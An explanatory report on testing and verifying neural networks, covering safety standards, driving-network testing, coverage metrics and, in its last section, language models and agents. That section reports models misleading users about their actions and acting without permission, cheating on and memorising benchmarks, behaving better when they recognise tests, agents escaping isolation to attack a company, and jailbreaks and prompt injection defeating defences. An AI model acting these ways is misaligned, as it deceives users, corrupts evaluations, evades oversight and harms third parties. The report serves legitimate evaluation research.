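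Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, consider a formal specification very hard, if not impossible, to write for tasks that imitate human perception. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that in most cases nobody has a precise definition of the inputs a network will encounter in use. The input condition is therefore usually missing too, as it was for the taxiing images. Researchers have proposed three ways to address this problem.

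#### Specify only part of the behaviour

Engineers can avoid defining "pedestrian" by specifying how the network's outputs for different inputs should relate. The table lists some of the property classes that Seshia and colleagues describe, with examples for a pedestrian detector.

| Class | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | The same answer near one known input | Slight noise does not hide a pedestrian in a test image |
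| Global robustness | Similar answers for any two similar inputs | The same, for every possible image |
| Semantic invariance | The same answer throughout a group of inputs | A pedestrian counts as one anywhere in the picture |
| Monotonicity | Outputs that never fall as an input rises | Confidence never drops as a pedestrian approaches |
| Fairness | No influence from sensitive attributes | Equal detection rates for women and men |

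A network that never detects anyone satisfies all five properties, because they compare the network's answers with one another rather than with the truth. Engineers therefore still need labelled examples to show that the detector works.

Global robustness is also too strict if "similar" outputs must be identical classifications. A series of tiny changes can turn a picture of an empty road into a picture of a pedestrian. If the network must give the same answer before and after each change, it must give the same answer for both pictures. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a weaker version that allows the answer to change near the decision boundary.

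Seshia and colleagues also propose semantic robustness, which compares scenes instead of pixels. If R turns a description s of a scene into an image, then

for all similar s and s′: f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′)).

SMIRK's simulator is an example of R, and s would include the pedestrian's position and speed. This property allows large pixel changes if the scene changes only slightly. But a proof would apply only to images that R can produce, just as the taxiing proofs are limited to images from their generator.

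#### Treat the data as the specification

A labelled data set gives the right answer for every example, so engineers can write requirements for the data and treat the examples as the definition. This is largely what the SMIRK team did. A verifier can extend the definition slightly by proving local robustness around each example. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Neural network verification for safety-critical applications*, describe how to obtain larger verified regions by first grouping similar examples with the same label. They suggest that a system could also use these regions at run time to judge which predictions to trust.

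However, a data set does not specify the correct output for a person who resembles none of its examples, as in the case of the construction worker. The people who select the examples can also leave the same cases out of both the training and test data. SMIRK's catalogue contains no girls or female road workers, and its requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so its tests cannot show how SMIRK would respond to someone who has fallen in the road. Tests of the X-ray classifiers had the same weakness because the test data contained the same misleading cues as the training data.

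#### Specify the whole system

It is much easier to define a collision than a pedestrian. Seshia and colleagues give a formula for an emergency braking system:

G [car moving ⇒ dist(car, object) > Δ].

G means "at all times", and Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula does not refer to pixels or define a pedestrian. Harmless perception errors, such as misclassifying a tree far from the road, do not violate it.

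A system-level property does not tell engineers what the network itself must do. Seshia and colleagues have derived conditions on the network's inputs from such properties, but these only indicate where to look for counterexamples. The formula is also incomplete, because a car that brakes for everything and never moves satisfies it. Engineers therefore need a second property that forbids unnecessary braking. If the system has to brake for a person but not for a traffic cone, that second property must again use the undefined word "pedestrian". A requirement to avoid any object in the car's path, like the one that could have helped in Tempe, does not need the word but may cause more false alarms.

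### Why ISO 26262 fitted networks badly

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, assumes that people write software line by line. It assigns each hazard a level from A to D based on its severity, how often the situation arises and how well the driver can control it. Stricter levels require more rigorous development and testing. The required methods include inspecting the source code and measuring structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have executed (Borg et al., 2018).

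Code review and code coverage reveal little about a neural network. The code for SMIRK's detector mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and the detector's behaviour depends on 7.5 million fitted parameters that a reviewer cannot interpret. Almost the same code runs for every image, so a single test can bring coverage close to 100 per cent.

The standard also concerns hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. SMIRK rejects the construction worker because its design is not good enough for the situation, not because any part has malfunctioned.

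### Newer guidance for cars

ISO 21448, known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), addresses such insufficient designs. ISO published it in June 2022, after the SMIRK team had worked from a draft. Developers identify scenarios that could trigger dangerous behaviour, then change the design or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. They verify the system in known hazardous scenarios and use validation to search for unknown ones. A newly discovered scenario, such as a worker whom the cage rejects, is added to the known ones and may require another design change.

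AMLAS, which is guidance from a university rather than a formal standard, gives more detailed instructions for the learned component. Its six stages cover the scope of the safety case, the requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment. Developers produce 34 documents and other items of evidence, and each stage ends with an argument that its evidence is sufficient. Borg and colleagues found that AMLAS and SOTIF worked well together, but even their minimal system needed a large safety case. Both AMLAS and SOTIF leave developers to decide what evidence is enough, so a figure from a worked example could become SMIRK's accuracy threshold.

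ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is specifically about AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262 and SOTIF with a life cycle for AI components, including safety requirements, data management, testing, a safety argument and monitoring after release. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full international standard.

### Aviation standards in late 2026

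Aviation has a similar problem, because its software standards require developers to trace requirements down to the code. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on a standard for machine learning (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE) since 2019. It covers the development and certification of aeronautical products that use AI, in aircraft and on the ground. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but an annual report from that month still listed it as under development (EUROCAE, 2026).

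The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its guidance, *Concept Paper Issue 2*, in March 2024. The paper further develops "learning assurance", which covers the data and training as well as the finished software, and addresses explainability and ethics. EASA sorts systems into three levels by how much people are involved. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems can act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. Issue 2 covers the first two levels. In 2026, EASA opened a consultation on a third issue, which adds Level 3 and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

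These concept papers are guidance, whereas NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first proposal for formal rules. It sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which EASA drafted in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. A second proposal will apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). In September, EASA had yet to publish its responses or the second proposal.

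## How much testing a driving network needs

Safety guidance for cars and aircraft largely leaves developers to decide how much test evidence is enough. Developers of a network that steers a car first need a way to tell whether it passed each test. SMIRK's simulator records exactly where the pedestrian stands, but a photograph of a real road does not come with the correct steering angle. Developers must also decide which situations to test and when to stop. Conventional software engineering has standard tools for these problems, and researchers have tried to adapt those tools to neural networks.

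### The oracle problem

The usual test oracle for steering is a human driver. The Udacity driving dataset, released for a public self-driving competition, pairs about 107,000 camera images with the driver's steering angle. It covers only roads somebody drove, and the driver's angle is rarely the only safe one. A new scene invented by a tester has no recorded angle. Software engineers call the lack of a practical way to determine the right output the oracle problem.

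*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes differential testing and metamorphic testing. Both let a tester find probable errors without knowing the right answer, by looking for outputs that are inconsistent with one another. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) therefore calls differential testing a "pseudo-oracle".

### Comparing several networks

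Differential testing gives the same input to several programs built for the same task. If two networks steer left and a third steers right, at least one of them is probably wrong.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied this idea to 15 networks, three for each of five tasks. The three driving networks were variations on DAVE-2, a steering network from Nvidia. DeepXplore starts from an image on which all the networks agree and changes it to increase

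Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁F_j(x)[c] + λ₂f_n(x).

Here F_k(x)[c] is network k's confidence in the original answer c, and j is a network chosen at random. The first two terms push network j away from c while keeping the other networks on it. The last term is the output of a neuron n that no test has activated yet, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the goals. DeepXplore follows the gradient of this sum, much like the attacks on image classifiers, but its changes may be large and visible. It can brighten or darken the whole picture, cover part of it with a rectangle, or add small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens.

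The three driving networks were very accurate on ordinary test images, with mean squared errors below 0.001. But by changing only the brightness of 2,000 images, DeepXplore found 1,720 inputs that made the first network disagree with the others, 1,866 for the second and 1,930 for the third. One network correctly turned left in the original image but turned right, into a guardrail, in a slightly darker version.

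Differential testing cannot find a mistake that all the compared networks make. Pei and colleagues consider this a minor problem because developers usually build and train their networks independently, but their own driving networks shared a basic design and training data. Three X-ray classifiers trained on the same images could all learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease, and comparing them would not reveal this. The method also requires several networks for the same task, which becomes expensive as networks grow.

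### Adding rain and fog

Metamorphic testing needs only one network. The tester specifies a rule, called a metamorphic relation, for how a change to the input should affect the output. *DeepRoad* (2018) gives the example of a program that calculates sines. Since sin(−x) = −sin(x), a tester can run the program on x and −x and check that one result is the negative of the other, without knowing the correct value of either.

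Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, used the relation that a car's steering angle should stay about the same when rain or fog appears in the image. Requiring exactly the same angle would cause many false alarms, so DeepTest allows some error:

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE.

θ̂ is the human driver's angle for the original image, θₜ is the network's angle for the altered one, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images. This version still needs a human label for each original image, but one label can serve for many altered copies.

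DeepTest evaluated three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in the Udacity competition. With λ set to 5, it reported 6,339 errors.

| Change to the image | Rambo (2nd) | Chauffeur (3rd) | Epoch (6th) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 4,112 | 201 | 135 |
| Rain | 27 | 650 | 64 |
| One simple change, such as brightness or blur | 49 | 152 | 129 |
| Combined changes chosen to activate more neurons | 666 | 89 | 65 |

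Almost two thirds of the errors come from one network in fog, so the total is weak evidence about driving networks in general. The total also depends on λ, and raising λ from 1 to 10 reduces the errors in rain from 6,133 to 63. Even a λ of 5 allows large errors. Chauffeur's mean squared error was 0.06, on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees, so the relation then tolerates an error of √0.3, or almost 14 degrees. The team inspected the reported errors and judged only 130 of them, about 2 per cent, to be false alarms.

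The relation is valid only if changing the image leaves the correct steering angle the same, and a 30-degree rotation may not. Tian and colleagues therefore counted errors from simple changes only where the network's average error stayed close to its original level. This reduces false alarms, but it can also exclude a change that makes the network fail badly on most images.

The team made the rain and fog with Photoshop filters and acknowledged that real weather may look different. *DeepRoad* uses generative networks to produce the weather. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, its images are better than DeepTest's, but the method requires training a generator first. DeepTest's altered images can also serve as training data. When Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch with some of them, its mean squared error on other foggy images fell from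 0.18 to 0.10. Both sets of images used the same artificial fog, so the result does not show how Epoch would perform in real fog.

### Why code coverage says little

Neither technique shows the developer when to stop testing. For conventional software, engineers often use code coverage to decide this, because tests cannot trigger a bug in code they don't run.

For neural networks, as for SMIRK's detector, full code coverage is too easy to reach. Pei and colleagues reached 100 per cent with ten random inputs on all 15 of their networks. They proposed neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

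NC(T) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|.

T is the set of tests, N is the set of neurons, and t is a threshold that the tester chooses. (The formula printed in *DeepXplore* requires every input to activate the neuron, but according to the text, one is enough.) The tester usually rescales each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose a layer has four neurons and the tester tries two images:

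| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Image B | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.5, image A activates neurons 1 and 3, and image B activates neurons 1 and 2. Together they cover three of the four neurons, or 75 per cent. The same two images cover 100 per cent of the neurons with a threshold of 0 and 25 per cent with a threshold of 0.75.

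Neuron coverage is also sensitive to the threshold in real networks. With a threshold of 0.75, ten images covered between 2.5 and 3.9 per cent of the neurons in Pei and colleagues' driving networks. With a threshold of 0.2, 100 unaltered images covered 97 per cent of the largest part of Rambo, so a developer relying on coverage could stop testing that part before trying any images with added fog.

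Pei and colleagues offered some evidence that neuron coverage measures how varied inputs are. In a digit classifier, two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons on average, while images of different digits shared about 46. Tian and colleagues found that coverage was related to the steering angle, but the correlation was strong only for Epoch (0.78) and negligible for Chauffeur and Rambo (about −0.1).

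### Tests that raised coverage but not quality

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked whether tests with higher neuron coverage are better tests. They took two standard attacks, including projected gradient descent, and added a term that rewards activating neurons more evenly. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks: four for handwritten digits, two for CIFAR-10 and two for driving.

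For each suite, the team measured neuron coverage at four thresholds and checked whether it correlated with three qualities: how many images the network got wrong, how natural the images looked according to two automatic scores, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible classes. The spread matters because a suite that always produces the same answer tests little. The team counted a correlation of at least 0.7 as strong.

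| Quality of the test suite | Correlations | Strong, and better with higher coverage | Worse with higher coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| More errors found | 64 | 2 | 33 |
| More natural images | 64 | 1 | 44 |
| More evenly spread answers | 64 | 3 | 21 |

For the driving networks, the correlations between coverage and errors found ranged from −0.45 to 0.30.

Coverage can mislead, as an experiment with digits shows. Harel-Canada and colleagues started with 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to raise coverage by about 40 per cent. The network then classified 45 per cent of all the images as an 8. Images of an 8 normally activate more neurons than those of other digits, so altering images until the network classified them as an 8 raised coverage without making the tests more varied.

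The search had to fool the network and activate neurons at the same time, and these goals can conflict. As the weight on coverage rose from zero to its maximum, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65 to 35 per cent. This conflict may therefore explain some of the negative correlations, and tests collected in another way might behave differently. But the team also examined tests generated by DeepXplore and DeepTest. It found no strong positive correlation with coverage for DeepXplore and only one for DeepTest, between coverage and the spread of answers. Many of the driving scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering angles as labels, so an "error" on one of them is meaningless because nobody could steer from a blank image.

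Other researchers reached similar conclusions. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier tools found errors because they searched for adversarial examples, and that high coverage probably contributed little. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites an experiment in which a team retrained networks on tests designed to increase coverage. Coverage rose, but the networks' quality did not improve accordingly.

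Neuron coverage also has a problem in principle. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of two neurons, one that detects vehicles and one that detects stop signs. A single image containing both objects covers both neurons, although the network may behave differently when only one object is present. A test suite can therefore reach full coverage with just one of a network's many activation patterns. Neuron coverage is easy to calculate because it does not account for the state-space explosion that makes proofs difficult.

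### The case for coverage, and newer criteria

Harel-Canada and colleagues consider neuron coverage a poor goal for generating tests, though they do not call it useless. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) defend the general idea of coverage more strongly in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, arguing that coverage differs from the ability to find faults. In conventional software, one test that triggers a bug usually covers less code than a full suite that finds none. A suite of adversarial examples may make a network fail every time and still leave ordinary driving untested.

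On this view, a weak correlation with successful attacks does not refute a coverage measure. The argument is reasonable, but it does not show that any existing measure works. Kim and colleagues suggest testing the measures against more kinds of fault, such as mistakes in the training code, but note that nobody has yet assembled a comprehensive collection of real faults for this purpose.

Newer criteria try to capture more than single neurons. Neural Coverage (NLC), proposed in 2023, measures how widely the outputs in a layer vary and how they vary together. For a layer with m neurons it is

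NLC = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(oᵢ, oⱼ)|,

where oᵢ is the output of neuron i and cov is the covariance across all tests. The total for the network is the sum over its layers. NLC needs no threshold, but Kim and colleagues show that this creates other problems.

Suppose two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10. The variance, which is the NLC of a single neuron, is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger suite includes both original tests. NLC's designers responded by ignoring any test that lowers the value, which makes the result depend on the order of the tests. The final value is 100 if 10 and −10 come first, but 62.5 if 5 and −5 do. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same ImageNet test images 20 times, the lowest value for one network was 10.42 per cent below the highest.

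NLC also has no maximum, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. In every network that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed over 89 per cent of the total. They propose replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which better reflects how the neurons vary together, but acknowledge that this would not solve the problems with order or stopping.

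They regard input domain coverage, another recent approach, more favourably. It uses a separate network to describe each image by a few features, then counts how many combinations of those features the tests include, without measuring the tested network's neurons. Kim and colleagues report that this coverage correlates strongly with finding faults. But the separate network, like the generators in the taxiing proofs, can only describe variation it has learned.

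### What a run without failures proves

Statistics can give a stopping rule without looking inside the network. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The probability that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs this probability to be at most 5 per cent:

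(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. They used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

n ≈ 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Less serious events are more common, so testing for them takes far fewer miles.

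| Event | US rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

Aviation commonly requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft.

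Even a car with half the human death rate would have only a 22 per cent chance of passing such a test by driving 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurred, the tester would need about 435 million miles in total to make the same claim, and if two occurred, about 578 million.

The calculation also rests on assumptions that road tests rarely satisfy:

- **Independent trials.** A thousand camera frames from the same street are not a thousand separate trials.
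- **Fixed software.** An update can introduce new faults, so strictly speaking the count starts again with each version. Developers who fix every problem they find never finish the test.
- **Representative conditions.** Miles driven on dry roads in Arizona say little about snow.

### What simulation adds

Simulation lets developers concentrate on dangerous situations, which are rare on the road. The overall failure rate per mile is

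p = Σₛ P(s) · P(failure | s),

where P(s) is how often situation s occurs per mile. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 100,000 miles. To show that a car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of these encounters, a tester needs 3,000 of them without a failure. On the road this would take 300 million miles, but a simulator can produce 3,000 varied encounters directly.

The saving depends on knowing how often each situation occurs and on leaving none out. A situation nobody thinks of is missing from the sum, and more simulated miles will not reveal it. Random simulation also spends much of its time on easy scenes, and Tian and colleagues consider it very unlikely to find many errors. Tools therefore search for difficult scenes, as in the tests of Boeing's taxiing system.

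Researchers can check a simulator by repeating its tests in the real world. In 2020, Daniel Fremont and others simulated a pedestrian crossing in front of a self-driving car, then repeated selected cases with a real car on a test track in California. About six in ten track runs based on unsafe simulations were also unsafe, compared with fewer than one in ten based on safe simulations. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing which cases to try on the track, but some simulated failures did not recur there, and at least one track run was unsafe even though its simulation was safe. The experiment covered few runs and only one type of scene, so these rates may not apply to other simulators or situations.

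### What driverless mileage shows

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported about 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 98 reported injuries over that distance, which is enough to measure a large difference between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo reported about 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than it estimated for human drivers in the same areas, and about 90 per cent fewer with serious injuries.

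A reduction that large is unlikely to be due to chance, though its exact size depends on the comparison. Waymo did the analysis itself and had to estimate how many minor crashes human drivers never report. The cars drove mainly in cities with mild weather, so the result may not hold elsewhere. It applies to the whole service, including the sensors, maps, conventional software and remote staff, so it cannot show how reliable any one network is.

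The same mileage provides much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate, 127 million miles of driving would lead to about 1.4 deaths on average. A fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would have a one in four chance of driving that far without a death. So even a record with no deaths would only support the claim that the fleet's death rate is below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, which is more than twice the national rate.

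A fleet whose true death rate is half the national average would need to drive roughly 1.7 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is safer than average. Its developers would almost certainly update the software many times along the way, so the result would describe an average over many versions and might not hold for the latest one.

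## Large language models and agents

A large language model, a network trained to continue text, accepts any request a person can type, whereas a driverless taxi performs one task on roads its operator chooses. Developers also connect language models to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, so that the models can carry out long tasks in many steps, and call a model set up this way an agent. All seven of Borg and colleagues' categories apply to language models and agents, mostly in a more severe form than in the earlier cases.

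### The number of possible prompts

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of different prompts of 1,000 tokens is

(10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

The neighbourhood of a small colour image contained about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images. A thousand tokens of text fill only a page or two, and many current models accept hundreds of thousands. At 200,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs is about 10 to the power of a million.

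Most of these prompts are gibberish, but excluding the gibberish helps little. If only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each position, 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sensible prompts would remain. A developer can't ignore the gibberish either, because an attacker can type it.

An agent also forms a closed loop with whatever its tools can reach. If it takes 50 steps and each step has 20 possible outcomes, a single prompt can lead to 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, different sequences of outcomes. In practice, one step may return a whole web page, which becomes part of the next input. The verifiers for taxiing aircraft used equations of motion to calculate the next state, but nobody has such equations for a website or a colleague's reply.

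A language model also usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so one prompt can produce different answers. A specification therefore has to limit a probability:

P(the answer breaks rule R | prompt x) ≤ δ for every prompt x it covers.

### What researchers have proved about text

Formal verification in natural language processing has mostly dealt with small classifiers. The safeNLP benchmark, part of the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, builds on a method from *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024). One of the benchmark's classifiers detects when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, a question that the law may require a chatbot to answer truthfully. Another identifies medical questions.

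A language model first turns a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The designers reduce this list to 30 numbers, and the classifier then assigns it a class. The specification defines a box around the embeddings of a sentence and several rewordings, and requires the classifier to assign the same class to every point in the box.

The verifier does not check the model that produces the embeddings, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. Most points in the box correspond to no sentence, which also makes counterexamples hard to interpret. Verifiers refuted most of the safeNLP specifications in 2026, but each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

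GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than 40 million times as many as a safeNLP classifier. Verifiers already struggle with the tiny vision transformers in the same competition as safeNLP, and compact proofs have not produced a useful bound for a whole language model.

A guarantee can cover a large model if the method treats it as a black box, as randomized smoothing does for images. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) does this for a filter that detects harmful requests. A program runs the filter on the whole prompt and on each version made by removing between 1 and d tokens from the end. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. If the filter flags a harmful request with nothing added, the program must also block that request with up to d extra tokens at the end, because the original request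 is one of the versions it checks.

When d is 20, this takes 21 checks. If the 20 extra tokens could be anywhere in a prompt of 100, the program would have to check more than 10²⁰ versions. The guarantee does not cover reworded requests or requests that the filter would miss even without the extra tokens. Each additional check also increases the chance that the filter blocks a harmless prompt.

### What a written behaviour specification makes checkable

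To judge a whole model, a developer has to say how it should behave. OpenAI does this in a long public document, the Model Spec, and Anthropic has written a constitution for its model Claude. Both state principles in ordinary language and explain which instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes tests of how well models follow principles in the Model Spec.

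Some requirements translate into conditions that a program can check. For an agent that sends emails, one could write

G [agent sends message m ⇒ user approved m earlier],

where G again means "at all times". A program can check this against the record of the agent's actions. Better still, the email software can refuse to send anything without approval. If that software works correctly, the requirement holds whatever the network does, so nobody has to verify the network.

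Other requirements depend on judgement. According to a newspaper report quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model had become worse in two ways. It sometimes misled users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. A tester can detect false reports by comparing them with the log of the model's actions. Whether the model needed permission is harder to decide, because it depends on what the user's request implied, and careful readers may disagree about that.

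Developers often use another language model as the judge, which works poorly when violations are rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 breaks a rule, and the judge correctly classifies 95 per cent of violations and 95 per cent of harmless conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations, it will flag 95 of the 100 real violations and 4,995 harmless conversations. Fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged conversations will be real violations, so people still have to read them all or use a second check.

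A written specification cannot cover every situation, and a test set cannot include even all the situations that the specification covers. OpenAI accepts that exhaustive testing is impossible and treats its tests as proxies for a model's behaviour in use.

### Faults in a coding benchmark

Computer programming should be one of the easier skills to test because a computer can run the answer. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI released in 2024, became a standard measure of programming skill. Each problem comes from a real fault in open-source software that programmers have since fixed. The model receives the unfixed code and a description of the fault, and has to write a correction. Hidden tests serve as the oracle. Some check that the fault is gone, and others check that everything else still works.

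Experts reviewed 1,699 candidate problems for OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified, three to each problem, and discarded those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. Progress later slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team confirmed any fault they found.

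| Finding | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation and reject other correct solutions | 35.5% |
| Tests check for functions that the description never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% |
| Total with serious faults | 59.4% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description does not mention that name, so a correct solution that calls the function something else fails. In another, the description covers one of three faults that the original programmers fixed together, but the tests check all three.

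The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that o3 often failed, and amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the full set. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had called the benchmark's error rate "relatively low" in its own review, but rated the benchmark flawed in September 2026. The audit would also have missed most problems whose tests are too lenient, because wrong solutions pass those tests and a model would rarely keep failing them.

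If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, a model that solved every other problem would score 83.6 per cent. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning identified, from memory, roughly which later version of the software had introduced the parameter, and included the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

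This suggested that the model's training data had contained the answers. To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, while another model checked that GPT-5 had not given away the answer. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Google's model, Gemini 3 Flash, could reproduce a problem's description and correction word for word from its identification number alone. OpenAI did not say what share of the problems each model had memorised.

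OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro. A later review found that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken as well, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Another testing organisation had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied the solutions from the project's history.

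### Cheating and test recognition

Cheating of this kind can make a result almost meaningless. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. The stricter scoring better shows how often the model does a task as asked, but it may understate what the model can do.

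A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it. Suppose a model breaks a rule in a share p of real cases, recognises a share r of tests, and behaves perfectly in the tests it recognises. The tester then measures

(1 − r) · p.

If r is 0.9, the true rate is ten times the measured one. More tests of the same kind would not reduce this error, because it doesn't come from sampling. None of the systems in the earlier sections had this problem, since a pedestrian detector, for example, has no way to recognize that an image is part of a test and respond differently.

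Large language models can often tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, according to the official safety report that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

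A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether recognition affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour by suppressing internal activity that accompanies it. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests, so recognition probably contributed to its good results. OpenAI now proposes to track whether models recognise tests during training and to set limits that would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also monitors models in training and in real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test.

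### Failures over long tasks

Long tasks give an agent more opportunities to go wrong. If an agent has an independent one in 1,000 chance of taking an unwanted action at each step, the chance of at least one such action is about 1 per cent over ten steps and 63 per cent over 1,000. The agent's surroundings also change as it works, so it may later face situations very different from any it was tested in.

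When OpenAI employees tried out a model built for long-running tasks, it failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and began to monitor whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. The new tests are based on the failures that employees saw, so they may miss others.

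Several agents together can behave in ways that tests of a single agent would miss. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The faults lay partly in the surrounding systems, which Borg and colleagues would treat as a matter of systems engineering. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely only on sandboxing (confining a model to a restricted environment). OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox.

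### Attacks through text

In a jailbreak, an attacker tries to make a language model ignore its rules. An agent also faces prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. Neither attack has a natural counterpart to ε, the largest permitted change to an image. The attacker can write anything, so researchers have no agreed neighbourhood of inputs within which to prove robustness.

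Adaptive attacks have broken many defences for language models, as they did earlier defences for image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time, although most had originally been reported to fail almost never. The problem persists in newer models. According to a report that thezvi quotes, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and it adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests.

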